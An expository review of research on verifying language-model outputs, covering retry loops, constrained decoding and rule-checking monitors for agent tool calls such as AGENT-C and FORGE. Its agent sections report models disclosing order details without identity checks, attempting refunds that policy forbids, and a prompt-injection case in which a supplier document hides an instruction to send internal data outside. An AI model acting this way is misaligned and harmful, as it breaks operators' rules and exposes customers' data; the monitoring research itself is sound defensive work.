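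The experiment used the same tests to check programs and to measure success. Any program that passed them counted as a success, even if it failed in an untested case, and the loop gave each model more chances to produce such a program. The experiment therefore measured how often a model passed the check, but not how many of the accepted programs were correct.

Retries also did little for models that almost never passed. Four of the smaller models passed the template task 0 to 2% of the time with one attempt and 0 to 6% with retries. Thompson calls such models "unqualified" and concludes that a model may qualify for one task and not for another, so developers would have to measure the success rate on each task before trusting the formula. Thompson's claim that architecture can substitute for model size therefore applies only to models already capable of the task.

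### Feedback against a fresh start

Later studies tested directly what Thompson's figures only suggest. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, all of which Thompson had also used, attempted 378 short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP+. When a program failed, the model received up to eight further attempts in one of four forms:

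- the original prompt again, with no mention of the failure (a fresh start);
- the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, which served as the placebo;
- the failed program with the failing input, the expected result and the actual result;
- the same details with an instruction to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model had solved by the end.

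| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh start | Bare notice | Test results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Test results seem to raise the smallest model's success by 12 points compared with a single attempt, the comparison used in Thompson's experiment, but they lower it by 6 points compared with a fresh start. Telling a model how it failed had no detectable advantage over telling it only that it had failed, at any model size. For the largest model, all four methods succeeded about equally often, but the written diagnosis used two and a half times as many tokens as a fresh start.

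Verma traces the loss to the model staying close to its failed program, which psychologists would call anchoring. A model that had its failed program in the prompt produced a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% after a fresh start. Adding solved examples of other tasks made no measurable difference, so prompt length was not the cause. The experiment also ran on two DeepSeek-Coder models, where the bare notice lowered performance by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 at 6.7 billion. Across all configurations, the loss was smaller for models that did better on first attempts. A stronger model's failed program is presumably closer to being right, so staying near it does less harm.

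These penalties are much smaller than Phi4-Mini's shortfall of more than 35 points, so anchoring of the usual strength would not fully explain it. They still show that the chance of passing can fall after a failure, contrary to what Thompson expected.

Showing a model its failed program and telling it the facts about the failure can have opposite effects on a retry. İşcan (2026) tested the two separately in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, using three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study used 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier samples had failed, and gave each method four new attempts. A task counted as solved only if a program passed both the visible tests and a second set that never appeared in the prompt, which is a stricter standard than Thompson's.

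Starting afresh solved 26 of the 290. Adding only the failed program and a request to fix it solved 8. Including facts about the failure too solved 26, while replacing those facts with generic remarks of the same form solved 11. The facts helped, but only enough to offset the harm from including the failed program.

İşcan's figures also show the danger of using one *ε* for every request. If each attempt had a 30% chance of passing, four new attempts would solve 76% of the remaining problems, but they solved 9%. A request that has already failed eight times is probably hard, so the failures are a reason to lower the estimated chance that the next attempt will pass.

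### Stronger models

Feedback becomes more useful relative to independent sampling as models improve. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five attempts at each of 164 Python problems and showed them the error message after each failure. All seven improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the first two retries. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared retrying with feedback to drawing five independent samples.

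| Model | Retries with feedback | Five independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Where the results differ, they differ by four to six problems. The comparison is also confounded, because the retries used greedy decoding and the independent samples used a temperature of 0.8. The experiment can't show how sampled retries with feedback would have performed.

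Arimbur also found that retries with feedback used fewer tokens than resampling for all four models, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. Much of that saving probably comes from the feedback loop ending as soon as a program passed, while the resampling run drew all five samples for every problem, including those the first sample had solved.

The kind of error had a clearer effect. Models repaired about 77% of the failures caused by an undefined name, where the error message identifies the fault, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. In the second case, the message shows that the answer is wrong but not why, so the model has to find the cause.

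Other work on code supports this distinction. *DynaFix* (2025) compared ways of repairing 255 faults in Java programs with GPT-4o, allowing up to 35 candidate repairs for each. The model fixed 71 faults when it received the test results after every attempt, and 70 when it generated candidates without that loop. Detailed information about what happened inside the running program helped substantially, even when the model received it only once. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found that test results gave the highest repair rate among several kinds of feedback, but that simple feedback remained competitive. That study compared only kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show how a fresh start would have performed.

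When the model has misunderstood the problem, reports on a faulty program are unlikely to help much. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that, for this reason, repeated repair can do worse than repeated sampling on competition programming.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ran the closest test with much stronger models, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 999 submissions per problem. In one condition, the software told the model whether each submission was correct. In the other, it replied only that it had saved the answer. In both conditions, a problem counted as solved if any submission was correct, except in medicine, where the researchers applied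 a cut-off to a graded score.

More submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 6 percentage points in advanced mathematics to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Retrying is therefore still worthwhile for strong models on hard problems, although newer models have since outperformed the ones tested.

Knowing that an answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with the verdict and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software faults, they added 16 points with it and 13 without it. The verdict had no statistically significant effect on success in mathematics, medicine or command-line work. It contained no explanation, so this experiment is closer to Verma's bare notice than to Thompson's error messages. Unlike the small code models, these models could often use the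 verdict. On questions with short answers, though, some of the gain may come from guessing again after ruling out an answer, and a loop in ordinary use would accept such a guess as readily as a reasoned answer.

The number of useful attempts also varied widely. Reaching 90% of the gain took three submissions in mathematics and medicine, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the command-line tasks, it took 14 submissions without a verdict and 5 with one. A retry limit of 3 would therefore be enough for some of these tasks but too low for others.

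McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several separate attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts did best on the medical and expert questions, where each answer stands alone. They did worst on tasks in which the model works in a computer environment that keeps its files and results. Starting over on those tasks discards the progress along with the mistakes, which is not a problem for the short Python functions in the smaller studies.

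Feedback had its clearest advantage in a study of planning. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), language models wrote plans for situations in which the same action can have different outcomes, such as moving through a randomly generated grid. A verifier computed whether each plan was good enough. With the same limits on attempts, returning the verifier's findings to the model raised the share of cases covered by a verified plan by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. The paper contrasts this result with earlier reports that resampling worked as well as feedback on tasks without random outcomes.

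A system can use more than one method. Tang and colleagues, whose work Arimbur describes, treat the choice as a trade-off between exploring new programs and improving a promising one, and their method decides which to do after each failure. A fixed rule could be simpler, such as making one repair attempt when the error message identifies the fault and starting fresh otherwise. The choice doesn't affect the guarantee about what enters the workflow, because every output must pass the same check. It affects only the number of attempts, which the developer can measure for each method before setting the retry limit.

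## Can the constraint be built into sampling?

A check on finished outputs can throw away a long text because of one misplaced bracket. Constrained decoding prevents that error by applying the rule during generation. In the toy case, where every output was a single token, constrained decoding produced the same probabilities as checking and retrying. With longer outputs, the two methods can give very different results, although both aim to return only verified outputs.

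### The distribution to aim for

The standard for comparison is the conditional distribution from the toy case, *p*(*y* | *y* ∈ *V*) = *p*(*y*) / *p*(*V*), where *y* is now a complete text in the verified set *V*. Rejection sampling, which draws complete texts from the same prompt until one passes, samples from exactly this distribution. Limiting the number of retries doesn't change the relative probabilities of the accepted texts, but adding error messages to the prompt does, because the model then draws from a different distribution.

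Rejection sampling is slow for long texts because each token adds another chance of breaking the rule. If that chance is 1% per token, a 500-token text has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of passing, and the system needs about 150 attempts for each accepted text. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 files followed the required grammar.

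### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding usually works by masking. Before each draw, a parser, a program that tracks the structure of a text, determines which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If a refund order has to be in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields inside braces, the first token must open a brace and the amount field must contain a number. Free software such as XGrammar and Outlines does this, and OpenAI offers constrained decoding to developers.

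Masking guarantees that no token makes a valid ending impossible, but it ignores how likely a valid ending is. Suppose a model begins its text with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. Without masking, it would finish a valid text 1% of the time after A and always after B. Masking blocks neither token, since both can lead to a valid text, so 90% of outputs still begin with A. Valid texts that begin with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 for those that begin with B. Under the conditional distribution, A should begin 0.009 / 0.109 of the outputs, or about 8%.

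After drawing A, the software has to steer the model into endings it would hardly ever have written. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it can't then complete "mortgage", and few sensible continuations remain.

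Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the same effect in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, it could only produce 00000.

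All those strings obeyed the grammar, but a grammar covers only part of what a user wants. The rest, here the instruction to end in 1, depends on the model's own probabilities, which masking distorts. This distortion would do no harm if every text in the verified set were equally good.

### Accounting for the ending

To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, the software should draw token *t* with a probability proportional to

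*p*(*t*) × Φ(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for the token and Φ(*t*) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after *t*, would finish a valid text. In the worked case these products are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1. Masking in effect sets Φ to 1 for every allowed token, so it is exact only when Φ is the same for all of them.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the resulting gap as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the worked case, the distance is 0.82. It was 0.996 when Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets, an extreme case in which the model's unconstrained outputs were valid about once in ten million draws. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts,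 the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Engineers call the method lossless because it preserves the large model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that speculative decoding with masking preserves the masked distribution, including its bias.

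Correcting the bias requires Φ, which depends on every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating Φ exactly for general grammars is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a hard search problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Practical systems therefore estimate it, and small errors can matter. If every estimate is within *δ* of the true value, and Φ averages *m* over the masked draws, the total variation distance at that step is at most *δ* / (*m* − *δ*). In the worked case *m* is 0.109, so errors of 0.01 could shift the share of A by up to 10 percentage points. Estimating Φ(A) as 0.02 instead of 0.01 would raise that share from 8% to 15%.

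Better estimates also take more computation. In a test with brackets and a very small model, masking alone left a gap of 0.418. Looking one token ahead added almost no computation and reduced the gap to 0.359, but it slightly widened the gap on three JSON formats. Simulating eight continuations for each candidate token reduced the gap on the bracket task to 0.018, but required 86 extra runs of the model per token. An exact calculation added no delay during generation, but it is possible only if the valid texts are few or regular enough for software to process in advance.

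### Learning from earlier attempts

Park and colleagues called sampling from the conditional distribution "grammar-aligned decoding". Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of Φ for the tokens in that sample to account for the probability that the mask removed. Suppose that in the worked case the rule blocks 99% of the probability at the token right after A. After ASAp samples one text beginning with A, its estimate of Φ(A) falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next text has about an 8% chance of beginning with A.

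In a real grammar the blocked probability is spread over a huge number of paths, and ASAp detects it only on the paths it has sampled. Park and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but the proof doesn't establish how many samples this takes. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that on the SQLite task, ASAp was still further from the target than plain masking after 100 samples.

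*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this early bias by letting the model make mistakes and discarding any text that contains one. Its algorithm, CARS, also records every invalid token at each position the text passed through and removes them all from later draws. In the paper's example, the rule allows sums such as 1+0+1, and the model writes 0++. Excluding only that beginning would remove 9% of the model's probability from future attempts, whereas excluding every recorded token removes about 63%.

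CARS samples exactly from the conditional distribution, starting with the first text it accepts, because it excludes only texts that rejection sampling would have discarded. To collect 100 different valid molecules written in a chemical notation, it needed 183 attempts on average, compared with 793 for rejection sampling. For 100 valid XML files (a structured data format), it needed about 440, while rejection sampling had not found 100 after 2,000 attempts.

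CARS works best when many failures share a beginning. If a rule instead requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of very many possible 19-token openings. CARS also helps most when a system draws many outputs from the same prompt, because a new prompt changes the probabilities and the records from the old one no longer apply.

### Correcting the bias within one request

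Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, the software weights each particle by the share of the model's probability that the rule allowed at that step. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, copying some and dropping others.

With 100 particles in the worked case, about 90 begin with A and 10 with B. At the next token, the A particles have a total weight of 0.9 (0.01 each) and the B particles have a total weight of 10, so about 8% of the new set begins with A. With only five particles, there is a 59% chance that none begins with B, in which case every output begins with A, and on average 60% of outputs begin with A. The method's guarantee holds only in the limit of many particles.

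Lipkin and colleagues make the method practical for rules that are slow to test. Masking tests every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which takes too long unless software can compute the results in advance. Their adaptive weighted rejection sampling draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the method sets it aside and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as masking but usually tests only two or three tokens. On a pattern-matching task, it was about 50 times as fast.

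The software would normally test every token to get the particle's weight. Instead, it runs a second round of draws and estimates the weight as (1 − *ψ*) / (*n* + 1), where *ψ* is the total probability of the tokens rejected in the first round and *n* is the number rejected in both rounds. Suppose the only tokens are a forbidden one with probability 0.99 and an allowed one with probability 0.01. The estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases and at least 0.5 in the rest, which averages to the correct weight of 0.01. Single estimates can be far off, but they are right on average, which is enough for the guarantee.

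The table gives the average scores of Llama 3.1 8B in their five tests.

| Task | One free output | One masked output | Ten free outputs, then a check | Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules | 15.0% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 56.8% |
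| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The scores for JSON and text patterns measure only whether the output obeyed the rule, not the quality of its content. On database queries, generating ten outputs and checking them did about as well as the more elaborate method and took about half the time (2.8 seconds versus 5.3). Sequential Monte Carlo had its largest advantage on planning goals, where unconstrained outputs were rarely right. The check in that task was unusually informative because it simulated a known correct plan to test whether the goal matched.

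Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one masked output and improve it step by step with a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. At each step, the software keeps a random part of the current text, possibly none of it, and writes a new ending with masking. It replaces the old text *w* with the new text *w*′ with probability

min(1, *p*(*w*′) *q*(*w* | *w*′) / (*p*(*w*) *q*(*w*′ | *w*)))

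where *p* is the model's probability for a text and *q* is the chance of proposing one text from the other. Every text in the chain obeys the rule, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the target as the chain runs.

In the worked case, a version of the chain that rewrites the whole text at every step always accepts a move from A to B but accepts a move from B to A only 1% of the time. After ten steps, 34% of outputs begin with A, and after 40 steps about 9% do. Rejection sampling is simpler and exact, and it would need only 9.2 attempts on average, so it is the better method here. If valid endings were a thousand times rarer after both A and B, rejection sampling would need about 9,200 attempts, but the chain would behave exactly as before because it compares valid texts only with each other.

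All these methods do extra work for each request or prompt. Özgü, Wu and colleagues at UCLA moved that work to an earlier stage in *The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026). For each grammar, they had the model write 1,000 unconstrained texts, recorded which were valid, and trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. This prediction serves as the estimate of Φ during generation. The mask remains in place, so the correction can't let an invalid token through.

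The simplest version with access to all this information came closer to the target than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which had to be stopped at 100 samples. It improved closeness on three of four database queries and worsened it on the fourth. The method is not guaranteed to reach the conditional distribution, and the study measured only closeness to that distribution, not whether the formulas or queries were correct. The method also needs some valid free texts to learn from, which would be a problem on a task like the SQLite files.

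### Running out of tokens

Masking can also fail to produce a valid text. Most systems stop generation after a set number of tokens, but an ordinary mask allows any token that could lead to a valid text of any length. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested this with function calls in JSON and a limit of 128 tokens. Even with sequential Monte Carlo and 16 particles, only 95.4% of the masked outputs were valid. Their ICML 2026 slides show a tool call in which the model keeps opening braces. Each brace is legal, but the text reaches the limit before the model has closed them all. A system that uses masking therefore still needs to check the finished text.

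They fix this by including the limit in the mask. They represent the rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of states in which each token leads from one state to another. The software works backwards from the last permitted token to calculate which states can still reach a valid end in the tokens that remain, and it blocks any token that leads to a different state. With this change, all outputs were valid. Generation was 10% slower than without constraints, while ordinary masking made it 8% slower.

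This guarantee covers only the output's form. Close to the limit, the mask may force the model to end a field early, which can leave half an address in valid JSON. The stricter mask also doesn't account for how likely a valid ending is, so Dang and colleagues offer a second version that estimates this with a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. With 16 particles, this version raised the share of correct function calls from 69.7% to 71.6%, but made generation three to ten times slower.

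### Do format constraints lower quality?

Parys and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that format constraints often lower a model's performance on the task. But in tests by Lipkin and colleagues, masked outputs scored higher than unconstrained ones on all five tasks. Much of this apparent conflict depends on what the masked outputs are compared with.

Masking never makes a valid text less likely, because at each step it divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, which is at most 1. So if every correct answer is valid, a masked output is at least as likely to be correct as a single unmasked output from the same prompt.

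Masking can give less accurate results than sampling freely and keeping only outputs that pass a check. Parys and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 52.5% correctly with masking and 57.6% with rejection sampling, which needed about two attempts per question. CARS reached 57.8% with 1.1 attempts. On this task, masking's distortion lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and avoiding it took little extra work.

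The worked case shows where such a loss comes from. Suppose that valid texts are right if they begin with B and wrong if they begin with A. A single free output is right 10% of the time, valid but wrong 1% of the time, and invalid the other 89% of the time, when the check rejects it. A masked output is also right 10% of the time, but it is valid and wrong the other 90%, because masking turns failures that the check would have caught into false acceptances. With rejection sampling, 92% of the returned outputs are right.

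A format can also exclude good answers. If a schema allows only a final number, the verified set excludes outputs that work through the problem first, and a model that needs those steps may get the number wrong. Exact sampling from the conditional distribution wouldn't help, because the schema itself rules out those steps. The developer can add a field for reasoning before the answer, or let the model write freely and constrain only a final version.

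*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes draft-conditioned decoding, which is named after the second of these options. The paper relates the distortion to the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Masking makes a valid text 2.7 times as likely as before if that total is 99% at each of 100 steps, and 1,024 times as likely if it is 50% at each of ten steps. A draft that already contains the answer should make the required tokens more likely, so that the mask removes less probability.

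Masking can also force an answer when the model would have declined to give one. If a form requires a customer number and the model doesn't have one, it might write, without the mask, that the number is missing. The mask blocks that sentence and makes the model supply digits. Under rejection sampling, the developer would notice a long run of failures, but a masked output looks normal. The schema should therefore allow "unknown" as a value. Software can also record how much probability the mask removes and abstain when the amount is unusually large.

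There is less evidence on variety. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a study of software that recommends web services, found that constrained decoding lowered entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. But it compared constrained with unconstrained output, and removing options will often lower entropy however the software enforces the rule.

Parys and colleagues provide a better comparison because both of their methods enforced the same rule. They used the outputs as starting inputs for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. More varied inputs tend to reach more of the program's code. In a program that reads XML, inputs from CARS reached about 7,985 lines and inputs from masking reached about 7,115, so masking seems to have reduced useful variety. In the molecule test, the difference in diversity was too small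 to distinguish from chance.

Most of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model is more likely to follow a format on its own, which probably reduces the distortion. An unusual or very strict format could still cause it.

### Rules for tokens and rules for whole texts

Software can enforce a rule token by token only if it can tell from an unfinished text whether a valid ending still exists. It can do this for syntax, schemas, type rules (such as requiring an amount to be a number), and lists of permitted values (such as the names of the tables in a database). It can also enforce a limit of 100 words by counting the words so far and ending the text in time. AGENT-C, a system for controlling agents, applies constrained generation to tool calls.

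Whether a program passes its tests or a summary is accurate usually depends on the whole text. For such rules, a developer can mask for syntax and then check the finished output, with retries as before. Masking never makes a valid text less likely, so it can't reduce the chance that an attempt passes the final check, and it often increases that chance. But if the final check is imperfect, masking's bias can still increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. CARS can also work with a partial check. If an unfinished text can't be judged yet, CARS waits until it is finished, which takes more attempts but keeps the distribution exact.

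Diffusion language models offer another way to handle rules about whole texts. They start with a completely masked or random text and refine all positions together over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction during this process, which searches for token probabilities that are as close as possible to the model's own and whose most likely text obeys the rule. The paper reports no violations in tests that required keeping a toxicity score below a threshold, giving molecules specified properties and following exact instructions about wording.

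The guarantee behind this method is narrower than the results suggest. It covers only convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, and a limit on toxicity doesn't generally define such a set. The method also assumes greedy decoding and isn't designed to reproduce the conditional distribution. Even when every text scores within the toxicity limit, some may still be offensive.

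No enforcement method can correct a wrong rule. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) tested this with hidden Markov models, a simpler kind of sequence model, on data in which certain stages had to occur in a fixed order. When the researchers swapped two stages in the rule, every output satisfied the supplied rule, but none satisfied the true one. Accuracy on individual items fell only from 98.1% to 92.8%, so a developer looking only at that figure might have missed the error. When the researchers supplied contradictory rules, the error was obvious because all 150 attempts ended without an output.

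## How are an agent's actions checked before they take effect?

An agent works through a series of tool calls, in which the language model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out. Constrained decoding can ensure that a refund request is valid JSON with a number in the amount field, but the text of the request doesn't show whether the customer has proved their identity or whether the shop has already paid the refund. Whether a call is right can depend on what happened earlier in the series, so a check on actions needs a record of those events.

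Some actions also can't be undone. When a draft of text is rejected, the software can discard it and sample again, losing only time. Sampling again doesn't reverse an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. The check therefore has to run after the model writes a request and before any software acts on it.

### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that uses rules in formal logic to check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. A developer can require that one call come before or after another, that a call occur at some point, or that every call to a tool meet a condition. The conditions can refer to a call's arguments (the values the model fills in), the results of earlier calls, and data the tools hold, such as the owner of an order.

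In one of the researchers' test cases, a simulated customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The shop's policy tells the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The researchers first tried an agent with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether another model is following a written policy. That agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity.

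In AGENT-C, the developer writes a rule that a successful identity lookup must come before any call for order details, and that the person identified must own the order. The software translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all the steps of a run or about the existence of one. Slightly simplified, the translation is

∀*t* [ tool(*t*) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t* ( tool(*t*′) = find_user_id_by_email and output(*t*′) = owner(*t*) ) ]

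where owner(*t*) is the customer to whom the order requested at step *t* belongs, according to the shop's database. In words, for every step that requests order details, there must be an earlier step that looked up a user by email and returned the owner of that order. The rule is stricter than the policy, which also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode.

Before a call runs, AGENT-C adds it to the record of the run and gives the record and the rules to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical conditions true, or proves that there are none. The solver looks for a way to continue the run to its end without breaking a rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead.

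Li's request could then proceed as follows:

1. The model proposes get_order_details as its first call. The rule requires an earlier step, and no continuation can add a step to the past, so the solver finds no valid run. AGENT-C discards the call before the shop's software sees it.
2. The model asks for Li's email address and proposes find_user_id_by_email. No rule forbids this call, so it runs and returns Li's user ID.
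3. The model proposes get_order_details again. Step 2 now satisfies the rule, and the database lists Li as the owner, so the call runs. If the caller had given another customer's email address, the owner would not match and the call would fail.
4. The model proposes the return. A second rule allows the refund only if it goes to the original payment method or to a gift card.

The last rule matters because a call can come at the right time and still have the wrong arguments. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund although its instructions forbade it, but the agent refused and passed the case to a human when AGENT-C was used.

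### Obligations, retries and the guarantee

Rules about later actions need different treatment. If a rule requires an agent to close every file it opens, the record breaks the rule as soon as the agent opens a file. AGENT-C still lets the agent open the file because closing it later would satisfy the rule. AGENT-C can't make the model close the file, but if the model tries to finish with the file still open, AGENT-C ends the run with an error.

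Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, make this distinction explicit. Their system, ContrAgent, blocks a call only if no continuation could repair the violation, and it counts an obligation as failed only if it is still unmet when the run ends. ContrAgent converts every rule in advance into a finite automaton, the kind of state diagram that Dang and colleagues used for length limits. Each call then only moves the automaton from one state to another, with no need to query a solver. Xiao and colleagues report that this takes orders of magnitude less time per call than the language-model judges and other guardrails they compared it with.

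When AGENT-C rejects a call, the model has to propose another. If the developer can run the model directly, AGENT-C combines the check with token masking and backtracks, deleting only the rejected call and generating a new one from that point. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for those models AGENT-C has to re-prompt, sending the whole prompt again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, backtracking completed 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for re-prompting. Re-prompting also discarded an average of 257 tokens per request, while backtracking discarded 18.

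The experiments ran Claude and the Qwen models at a temperature of zero, where resending the same prompt will usually produce the same forbidden call. After a set number of failures, AGENT-C adds an error message to the context, and this message probably led Claude to make a different call. The tests therefore don't show how much random sampling would have helped.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, then after any call that AGENT-C allows, there is still a way to continue the run without breaking them. The proof makes no assumptions about the model. If the solver can't reach an answer within its time limit (two minutes in the experiments), AGENT-C discards the call.

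The guarantee depends on the facts the solver receives. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run, but in a real shop a colleague might cancel the order between the check and the refund. Some rules also require the customer's explicit consent, which the researchers added a tool to record. If the model calls this tool itself, as it does the others, it could record consent that the customer never gave, and the solver could not detect the error.

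### What the AGENT-C tests measured

The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written policy for each domain. A second language model plays the customer. They ran 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each domain, they also added 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's booking. They ran each task three times.

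Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed every rule. Across all 199 tasks, AGENT-C raised it from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues also report that task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The table shows their results for the ordinary tasks in each domain.

| Model and domain | Obeyed every rule without AGENT-C | Succeeded without AGENT-C | Succeeded with AGENT-C |
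|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The paper's overall success rates don't follow from these results. Averaging the table's rates, weighted by the number of tasks, gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Claude's gain is about three points either way, but GPT-5's is 3.3 points instead of the reported 4.5, and both models' success rates are lower than the paper's overall figures.

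Perfect conformance follows from the proof, as long as the software has no bugs. It means only that the agents obeyed the written rules, which doesn't guarantee that they acted well. For example, an agent could return the wrong item and refund the right card without breaking any of the rules above. In the airline tasks, both models obeyed every rule and still failed more than half the time.

Task success is the more informative result, because a check that blocks calls could easily have lowered it. But the study counted a task as a success only if the agent also obeyed the rules. Claude broke a rule in 7% of the ordinary retail tasks, so its four-point gain could come entirely from tasks it would otherwise have completed by breaking a rule. The figures show that enforcing the rules didn't lower these models' overall task success, but not that it made the models more capable.

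The difference was largest on the adversarial tasks. Without AGENT-C, Claude obeyed every rule in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the customer's forbidden request in 5. GPT-5 obeyed every rule in 12 tasks and produced a harmful outcome in about 4% of runs. With AGENT-C, both models obeyed every rule. The study counts an outcome as harmful only if the agent broke a rule, so by that measure neither model caused any harm.

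With Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C moderately increased the average time for an ordinary task, from 333 seconds to 480, and raised success in the retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%. AgentSpec, a simpler system of triggers and conditions, reached only 37.4% in retail but did slightly better than AGENT-C in the airline tasks, with 38.7% compared with 35.8%. DynaGuard lowered retail success to 9.6%, so a guard that makes poor judgements can be worse for the customer than no guard.

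Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and may break fewer rules on their own. The proof would still apply to them, but the gains in the table might differ.

### Exact rules and reliable facts

Later work supports exact rules but also shows how much they depend on the record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks what may have influenced each action. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider, then reads a confidential file and tries to send an external email. FORGE blocks the email because the agent has read both untrusted and confidential material. It would allow the email if the agent had read only public documents.

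This works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, FORGE was about as secure as an existing method that tracks information flow, and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user wants, that every action passes through the monitor, and that the facts given to the monitor are accurate.

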